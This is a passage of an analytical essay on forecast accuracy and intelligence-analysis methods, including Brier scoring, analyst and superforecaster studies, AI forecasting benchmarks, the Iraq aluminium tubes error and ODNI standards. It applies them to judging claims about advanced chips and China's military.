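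A third method is to compare companies that the same rule affects differently. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should hurt developers that rent chips abroad, such as Moonshot, more than those that use Huawei chips at home, while the safeguards against distillation should affect both groups. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 but releases from developers using domestic chips don't, the rule is the most likely cause. Even then, an analyst would have to find out which models PLA units were using and whether the delayed model would have let them do anything they couldn't already do.

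## Scored forecasts and what they show about accuracy

Both sides of the chip debate rely on predictions about questions such as whether the PLA will field AI-directed swarms or whether Huawei will replace Nvidia. Researchers have scored thousands of predictions about foreign governments, and the results give some idea of how far to trust new predictions.

### How to score a probability

The standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

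A good average score takes two skills. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given 70% occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose ten PLA tenders are open and four will end in a delivery. Analyst A gives each a 40% chance. A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the tenders apart, and scores 0.24 on average. Analyst B gives 80% to the four that will succeed and 20% to the other six. B discriminates perfectly and scores 0.04, but is underconfident, because every event B gave 80% happened.

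A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If only one tender in a hundred led to a delivery, an analyst who always said 1% would score about 0.01 without knowing anything about any particular tender. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares the models' scores with the score from always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of such events.

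### Canadian analysts who kept score

From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put numerical probabilities on forecasts in internal versions of their reports, for example a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, using outside experts to judge what had happened.

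The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts had real skill. They put 94% of the events on the correct side of 50%. Earlier academic studies had led people to expect much worse, because they found political experts overconfident and not very accurate. Those studies used different questions, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

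Leaving vague forecasts out of the main score could have made accuracy look better than it was. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too imprecise to judge clearly, and 16% of all the unconditional forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. Mandel and Barnes rescored the data with each group included, counting "could" as 50%, and the average score worsened only to 0.090 and 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, their follow-up on 2,013 forecasts, again found good accuracy and no support for the idea that easy topics explained it.

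The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that calibration improved most when they raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2. This changes a 75% forecast (odds of 3 to 1) to about 92% (11 to 1).

Underconfident forecasts can exaggerate a threat, even when the analyst is only being cautious. The same correction turns a 10% chance of a disaster into about 1%, so an official who used the uncorrected figure in the rule p × L × r > C would overstate the expected loss more than tenfold. The 1% is only a rough estimate, because the correction is a curve fitted to all the forecasts. But the curve suggests that "very unlikely" dangers came true less often than the analysts said.

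The analysts didn't generally overestimate how likely events were, since their average probability was within one percentage point of the share that happened. This doesn't rule out threat inflation, because some of the events were alarming and others reassuring. An analyst who overestimated the chance of wars and underestimated the chance of peace deals equally would still have an accurate average. A proper test would involve marking each event as good or bad for Canada and comparing the errors in the two groups. Mandel and Barnes compared forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but not by whether the event was good or bad for Canada.

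American intelligence agencies could score their own estimates for accuracy, but Friedman and Zeckhauser found in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that they did not do so systematically. Without scores, nobody could check whether critics were generalising unfairly from a handful of cases, as many scholars and officials believed.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

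American intelligence agencies paid for two large forecasting experiments. In 2010 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), helped launch a prediction market on a classified network. Participants traded shares that paid 100 points if an event happened, so a price of 60 points implied a 60% chance. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

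From 2010 to 2015, IARPA funded the other experiment, a public tournament in which university teams competed to produce the best forecasts of world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Mellers and colleagues, covers two years in which 743 of the project's volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so luck can't explain most of the differences between them.

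The project improved its forecasts in several ways. It trained some volunteers to start from base rates and watch for common biases. It put some in teams, which did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Each year it grouped the top 2% together as "superforecasters". It also combined everyone's answers with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. Moving the result this way makes sense because people often have different evidence. If ten people each say 70% for partly different reasons, their combined evidence probably justifies a forecast above 70%.

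In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepted messages. Many people have since cited this as proof that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts. The best data come from a later IARPA comparison on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at the company that grew out of the project, put the project's best method 34.7% ahead of the classified market. If the market had scored 0.20, that method would have scored about 0.13.

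That large margin doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts, because the winning method pooled superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, and IARPA had no separate score for superforecasters alone. Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) attributes part of the lead to the formula used to combine the forecasts. Volunteers using a prediction market did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The winning formula was also chosen afterwards from about twenty, although several others reportedly came within 2%.

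The analysts chose which questions to answer, so they may not have been forecasting in their own fields either. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, could bet on the price of the rouble.

Samotin and colleagues also report that the classified market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But the reports mostly expressed likelihoods in words, so researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them and guess the probabilities they implied. Arb Research notes that the readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. The reports' apparent accuracy therefore depended heavily on who read them.

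The tournament results suggest that outsiders using public information and a good formula can at least match insiders on questions that public information can settle. That gives independent forecasts about chips some credibility. But secret information should help most with facts that never become public, such as which chips are in a PLA laboratory, and the tournament could include few questions about those.

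The agencies made little use of either experiment. Funding for the classified market ended in 2020, and one official thought only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials, mostly people with ties to forecasting projects, and 60% blamed bureaucratic politics for the limited use. Numerical forecasts threaten the standing of senior experts and expose analysts to blame when the forecasts look wrong. Vague phrases, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's "most significant potential", protect both groups from these risks.

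### AI systems as forecasters

Until recently, a set of expert forecasts on chip claims would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. AI systems can now produce forecasts of similar quality in minutes, at least on some kinds of question.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, worse than superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, adds in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers.

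A more serious problem is that many of the questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. One earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that the institute had tested by August and found that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price. A good score on these questions may therefore show only that a system copies the market price, which it could not do on a chip question with no active market.

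*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out another flaw in tests on settled questions. A model may have met the answer in its training data or in a web search. Live contests avoid this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

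Top AI systems are about as good as top people on short-term questions with public answers. They have not shown the same skill on questions about what a policy would change, which matter most for chip denial. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

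### Forecasts about AI were mostly too low

Good forecasters have done unusually badly at predicting AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

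| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
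| Large effects on GDP and employment | not by now (most forecasters) | none so far |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The review is informal, and Todd scored his own forecasts along with other people's, but most of the results are easy to check.

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. A forecaster who wrongly guessed that it wouldn't would have been too low on nearly every test. American forecasts of the Soviet missile build-up were also too low in the 1960s, but the CIA's 1989 review found that later forecasts of Soviet modernisation were too high. A run of low forecasts is a reason to correct the next one, but not to assume that it will also be too low.

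The record is a reason not to dismiss AI warnings as hype. Someone who had learned from the missile gap to discount alarming claims about technology would have been badly wrong about AI since early 2025. If an official had warned in 2024 that AI would soon find mathematical proofs that had eluded specialists for decades, the warning would have sounded inflated but been correct. A sceptic therefore needs a specific reason to think a claim about future AI capabilities is overstated.

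Forecasts of what AI can do could be too low while forecasts of what the PLA will do with it are too high. The last row of the table shows that forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment so soon, even though it became much more capable than they expected. Armies, like companies, need time to change how they work. Cyber operations may be an exception, because a better model can find software flaws without the military having to retrain its troops.

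Expertise may matter more here than it did in the IARPA tournament. Arb Research suggested in 2022, with only 40% confidence, that knowledge of machine learning could improve forecasts about it, and Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters is consistent with that. On a wider range of subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall on 38 questions. For chips, useful experts would need to understand both AI and the PLA.

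### Four questions about chips

A claim about chips can be scored once it has a date and a rule for deciding whether it is true. The questions below cover the four links. "Restricted" means the chip needed a US licence for export to China when the PLA bought, sought or used it.

| Link | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By 31 December 2027, will there be public proof that a PLA unit received at least eight restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022? | A court record, sanctions notice or official audit that names the unit and confirms delivery. Tenders and awards don't count. |
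| Use | Will PLA researchers publish at least ten papers between January 2027 and June 2028 that report using restricted Nvidia chips for a military task? | Two reviewers who read Chinese search an agreed database on 1 July 2028, using a list of military tasks written in advance. |
| Effect | By 31 December 2028, will the PLA or the US government publish a test in which AI that relied on restricted chips made a military task at least 25% faster or more accurate? | The publication gives results with and without the AI, and identifies the chips or the model. |
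| Denial | If the United States stops licensing H200 sales to China by 30 June 2027, will most PLA tenders for restricted Nvidia chips from the second half of 2027 still lack a winner on 30 June 2028? The same question applies if licensing continues. | Researchers publish a list of all such tenders with their outcomes. Only the version whose condition comes true counts. |

The use question deliberately excludes models trained on restricted chips. PLA units have already requested DeepSeek's models by name, so a question that included such models would probably resolve "yes" quickly. That question would be worth asking separately, because the stronger case for restriction depends on commercial models.

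The effect question will probably resolve "no" even if the chips help a great deal, because armies rarely publish such tests. A forecaster could sensibly believe in a large effect and still give the question 5%. A "no" would therefore be weak evidence about the effect, though a "yes" would be very informative.

For denial, the useful number is the gap between two forecasts. Suppose forecasters give a 60% chance that most tenders will fail if licensing stops and a 45% chance if it continues. Stopping the licences may account for only part of that 15-point gap, because Washington is more likely to stop them after a scandal about PLA purchases, and a scandal would also frighten suppliers away. Alexander describes the same problem with elections and the economy, and one possible remedy, which is to ask about many combinations of circumstances and vary only the policy. Nobody has shown that this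 works, but the Forecasting Research Institute is trying it on a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

Even a clear answer would only partly show whether denial works, because a unit whose tender fails may still do its task as well as before.

Sites such as Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative already host questions about world events. If officials, Nvidia and outside researchers all answered these four, readers could see where they disagree. An official and an Nvidia executive might both answer 85% on access but answer 60% and 10%, respectively, on denial. Arguing further about smuggling would then not resolve their disagreement.

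### Outcomes that are secret, distant or rare

Four questions are too few to show who is the better forecaster. Suppose the events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25. It would take about 80 unrelated questions for that gap to be twice its likely random error. Questions about chips are closely related, so even more would be needed.

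Long-range claims are hard to score because most tournament questions closed within about a year, while some claims about chips concern the balance of power in the 2030s. Forecasters can answer questions about earlier signs, such as Huawei's output in 2027, but they could get those right and still be wrong about a war.

Accuracy is even harder to judge for rare disasters. If one forecaster puts the chance of a war over Taiwan next year at 1% and another at 5%, and no war comes, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025. That difference is trivial, but the fivefold difference in p could reverse a decision about restrictions under the rule p × L × r > C. Even decades of peace might not show which forecaster was right.

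Secrecy is the easiest of these obstacles to reduce. An intelligence agency that knows whether a PLA unit received its chips can score its analysts' forecasts privately. The Canadians' records made this kind of scoring possible. The agency could then publish the number of forecasts, the average score and whether the errors made China look stronger or weaker, without revealing the questions.

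## Experiments on methods for improving intelligence analysis

Scores measure the accuracy of past forecasts but don't show how to improve future ones. American intelligence agencies have had official standards for this since 2007. They adopted the standards largely because of a mistake about dual-use goods.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 and 2002 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. In 2005 a presidential commission, whose findings OnTheIssues reproduces, blamed the error on a failure to do proper technical analysis.

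The CIA inferred from the size of the tube orders that Iraq was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). Nuclear experts at the Energy Department's laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the tubes were more likely for short-range rockets, which Iraq had openly declared. The CIA's side replied that rockets didn't need such good tubes. According to Brookings, other engineers answered at the time that unskilled designers who don't trust their own judgement may copy a foreign rocket as exactly as they can, which takes high-quality tubes.

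The table sets out the main evidence. The last three rows come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*.

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If they were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted a very large number | Expected | Expected |
| It wanted high quality | Expected | Plausible, if engineers were copying a foreign design |
| Size and alloy matched rocket tubes Iraq had bought in the 1980s | A coincidence | Expected |
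| Iraq had already tested much better centrifuges before the 1991 Gulf War | Surprising | No bearing |
| Nobody saw Iraq seeking the hundreds of thousands of other parts that centrifuges need | Surprising | Expected |

The CIA relied mostly on the first two rows, which barely distinguish the two explanations. The absence in the last row is stronger evidence than absences usually are, because the agencies were watching Iraq's purchases closely enough to catch the tubes.

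Counting how many agencies held each view gave the wrong answer about the tubes, because the Energy Department had the best centrifuge experts in the government. But in the October 2002 estimate, the department rejected the CIA's view of the tubes and still wrongly agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

The agencies' error was probably honest, but what officials told the public is harder to excuse. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Carnegie Endowment (2005), citing *The New York Times*, notes that her staff had heard months earlier that the Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets.

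Analysts could make the same mistake with a PLA tender for Nvidia chips. The laboratory may insist on an H100 because its project needs one, or only because its engineers are copying what everybody else uses.

### What Directive 203 requires

In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the intelligence agencies, and required it to ensure that their analysis was objective and well made. Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, traces the effort to improve analysis to the commission that examined the Iraq error. ODNI first issued its standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had only technical amendments, including one that requires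 annual training. The Federation's index listed no replacement in July 2026.

The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including any motive or bias. They have to separate evidence from assumptions and say what would follow if an important assumption were false. They should assess plausible alternative explanations, name signs that would change their judgement, and report any significant disagreement between agencies.

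The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might also give a 50% chance that a PLA unit has received its chips because there is almost no evidence. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

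Some practitioners think the nine tradecraft standards have the wrong priorities. One argument, published in The Cipher Brief, is that usefulness to decision-makers, listed fifth, should come first. Analysis that arrives too late is worthless, but a slanted report can be very useful to an official who wants support for a policy.

These standards would have exposed the weakness of the case about the tubes, but they apply only to intelligence agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not have to meet them when it wrote that advanced chips were "critical" to hypersonic missiles, and members of Congress do not have to meet them either.

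### Cuts and political pressure since 2025

ODNI, the office responsible for the standards, has shrunk. It had nearly 2,000 staff when Tulsi Gabbard took over in February 2025. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that in August she announced plans to cut the staff to about 1,300 and closed two units, including the Strategic Futures Group, which she accused of "injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work. By July 2026 the office was little more than half its original size. About 20 people had left or lost their posts at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that they included the senior officer overseeing analysis of China.

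The CIA also stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025, which reduced the number of reports that combine the agencies' views. An official quoted by Banco and Landay (2026) in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* said the CIA had recently resumed work on some of the assessments. But on 23 November Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported that the agency was still reluctant to lend the council analysts. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has asked some of the dismissed staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that Clayton wants to restore the office's traditional work of coordinating the agencies.

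The Council on Foreign Relations observes that both political camps accuse analysts of bias. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was not directing a criminal gang, which undercut the White House's legal case for deportations. Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head the next month. The Washington Times (2026) describes the administration's reaction to the finding as a main complaint of Democrats. The administration makes the opposite charge. In February 2026 the CIA withdrew or revised 19 reports from the previous decade that it said had failed the standards (CIA, 2026). It did so after a review by the president's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board that had pressed for Team B. The three reports it released concerned white extremist women, gay and transgender activists, and contraceptives. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*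 (Stabile, 2026) defends the analysis in the report on white extremist women and calls the withdrawals political.

The CIA's ombudsman surveys its analysts every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that the number of analysts worried about political influence has risen significantly since Trump's return. The survey was voluntary and the response rate is unknown, so worried analysts may have been more likely to respond.

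None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted an estimate about chips, but one case involves China directly. In July 2026, the administration released documents to support its claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. Griffin notes in *Estimating the estimators* that the Associated Press found they showed the opposite. Clayton has also run AI policy for the White House since October, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The person responsible for impartial estimates of Chinese AI therefore also helps make the policies that those estimates might support or undermine.

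### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for improving intelligence analysis is analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table about the tubes is a simple version of this method.

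David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They gave 50 intelligence analysts a description of a person and asked how likely it was that the person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and which features were typical of it, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Half had just learned the method and used it, while the other half used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate.

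In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel examined how analysts reasoned. Analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. Both papers appear to describe the same 50 analysts, so they amount to one experiment. In 2020, Karvetski and Mandel tested the method again with 227 people and less reliable evidence, and it again gave no advantage.

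One possible reason is that counting marks ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose three items are each 1.2 times as likely if the tubes are for centrifuges, and a fourth is ten times as likely if they are for rockets. By count, the evidence favours centrifuges three to one. Multiplying the ratios gives 10 ÷ (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), or nearly six to one in favour of rockets.

The experiments may understate the method's value because they supplied the explanations, while its main benefit in real work may be to make analysts think of explanations they would have missed. This wouldn't have helped with the tubes, because everyone involved already knew about the rockets.

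### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's view. In a 1986 experiment on business students, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but enjoyed the work less.

A sincere dissenter seems to help more than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared the two in small groups discussing a problem. Each group included either a sincere dissenter or a person playing one of three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants who heard the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view. People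 may feel they have dealt with objections once they have heard them.

Nemeth's team measured the quality of ideas rather than accuracy. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy in 2006, when they asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups whose members began by disagreeing did better, even when every member's initial preference was wrong. An earlier experiment by the same team, on 201 employees and managers, found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their preference.

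These results suggest choosing people who already disagree before the discussion starts and who, unlike Team B's members, do so in both directions.

### Numbers and words

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled asking the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

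Directive 203's fixed scale is meant to solve this, but readers don't remember the scale. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this on 924 people in 2019. Participants' interpretations matched the directive's meaning 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Offering the scale behind a link or in a pop-up made little difference.

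That experiment concerns communication. The main evidence on accuracy is *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, a 2018 paper in which Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the ranges that common probability words cover. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss of accuracy for a single forecast is usually small. If the true chance is 60% and an analyst reports the middle of "likely", 67.5%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.075², or about 0.006. But the analyst already has the more exact number, so reporting it takes no extra work.

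Officials often object that numerical probabilities make guesses look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this objection with national security professionals in 2017. Participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. Using numbers therefore seems riskier for untrained analysts who make estimates than for officials who read them.

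### Averaging and adjusting

The largest gain in accuracy in the tribe experiment came from arithmetic that the researchers did afterwards. Many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100%. If somebody gives four tribes 40%, 40%, 30% and 30%, the total is 140%, and a simple correction is to take 10 points off each. Mandel and colleagues corrected the answers in a similar way and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

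Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. If the right answer is 50% and three analysts say 30%, 60% and 75%, their average error is about 18 points, but their average answer is 55%, an error of only 5. If they say 60%, 65% and 75%, all too high, their average answer is off by about 17 points, the same as their average error. Averaging could not have corrected the error of the agencies that forecast at least 140 Soviet ICBMs for 1961, because their forecasts were all far above the actual number, four.

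### Help from AI

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, published in a journal in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. People with a strong assistant were 24–28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no predictions. An assistant designed to be overconfident helped almost as much as one designed to give good advice, so much of the benefit may have come from simply discussing the question. The models in this study were far weaker than those of late 2026.

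In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too heavily. Those who knew nothing about AI slightly distrusted it, and those who knew a lot struck a better balance between trust and distrust.

AI could also create shared errors, which averaging can't remove. If every agency uses similar models to translate and sort PLA tenders, as CSET did with its 9,000 requests, one systematic mistranslation could mislead all of them.

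The next table compares the evidence for each method.

| Method | Main test | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | 50 analysts, then 227 other people | None, or slightly worse |
| Devil's advocate | Business students | Better recommendations than consensus, but probably less help than real dissent |
| Real dissent | 135 groups choosing a job candidate | More correct choices |
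| Exact numbers in place of words | 888,328 forecasts | Small, consistent gain |
| Correcting totals, then averaging | The same 50 analysts | Average error down 61% |
| AI assistant | 991 people, six questions | 24–28% better |
| Listing assumptions and warning signs | Hardly any controlled tests | Unknown |

The last row includes some of the directive's central requirements. Nobody has shown that these requirements make analysts more accurate, but they are still worth following because they let a reader check an argument.

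### From the laboratory to secret questions

Participants in most of these experiments spent an hour or so on a puzzle whose answer had no effect on their careers. By contrast, an analyst studying the PLA works for months on evidence that is incomplete and may be deliberately misleading, for superiors who may prefer one answer.

This difference weakens some findings more than others. The finding on averaging depends least on the setting, because for any group and any question, the squared error of an average can never exceed the average of the individual squared errors. The size of the gain does depend on how independent the errors are. The case against analysis of competing hypotheses is less certain. A written table might help someone tracking 400 documents over six months, and no experiment described here tested that.

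The results on dissent are probably the least applicable to real intelligence work. An intelligence officer who contradicts the White House may lose a post, whereas students risk nothing by disagreeing about a job candidate. Dissent also has to be heard, and the written objections about the tubes stayed secret until after the invasion.

Agencies could run better tests themselves by randomly assigning a method to half the teams whose questions will have answers within a year, then scoring every team in private. The tribe experiment shows that working analysts will take part.

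### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "Advanced chips will transform China's military" does not specify a date, which chips, which part of the military, or how much change would count as a transformation. The version below follows the directive, and its probabilities are rough judgements based on the public evidence.

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Judgement | By 31 December 2029, it is unlikely (about 25%) that AI models trained on restricted American chips will let the PLA do at least one of three tasks 25% faster or more accurately than models trained on Chinese chips would. The tasks are finding flaws in software, coordinating more than 80 drones and locating mobile missile launchers. |
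| Confidence | Low, because no public source measures how well the PLA does any of these tasks. |
| Sources | PLA tenders, which are good evidence of demand and weak evidence of delivery; estimates of Chinese chip output; statements by Chinese AI companies. Many of the researchers favour restrictions, and Nvidia wants to sell. |
| Main assumption | The PLA will keep adopting commercial models. If it relies on its own models, trained on Chinese chips, the probability is lower. |
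| Alternative explanation | The PLA improves mainly through better data and training, using published models that run on almost any chip. |
| Sign that would change it | If PLA units test models trained on Chinese chips by the end of 2027 and find them about as good, the probability should fall to about 10%. If they postpone projects because those models are not good enough, it should rise above 40%. |

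The 25% comes from multiplying four guesses: a 95% chance that the PLA will have models trained on restricted chips, a 90% chance that it will use them for one of the three tasks, a 60% chance that they will improve the task by a quarter, and a 50% chance that models trained on Chinese chips would fall that far short. The product is about 26%. A reader who thinks Huawei will solve its memory shortage can lower the last guess to 20%, which gives about 10%.

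An agency could improve on one analyst's guess by asking five analysts to answer separately before they discuss the question. If they said 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 60%, the average would be 30%, and publishing all five answers would show how much they disagreed.
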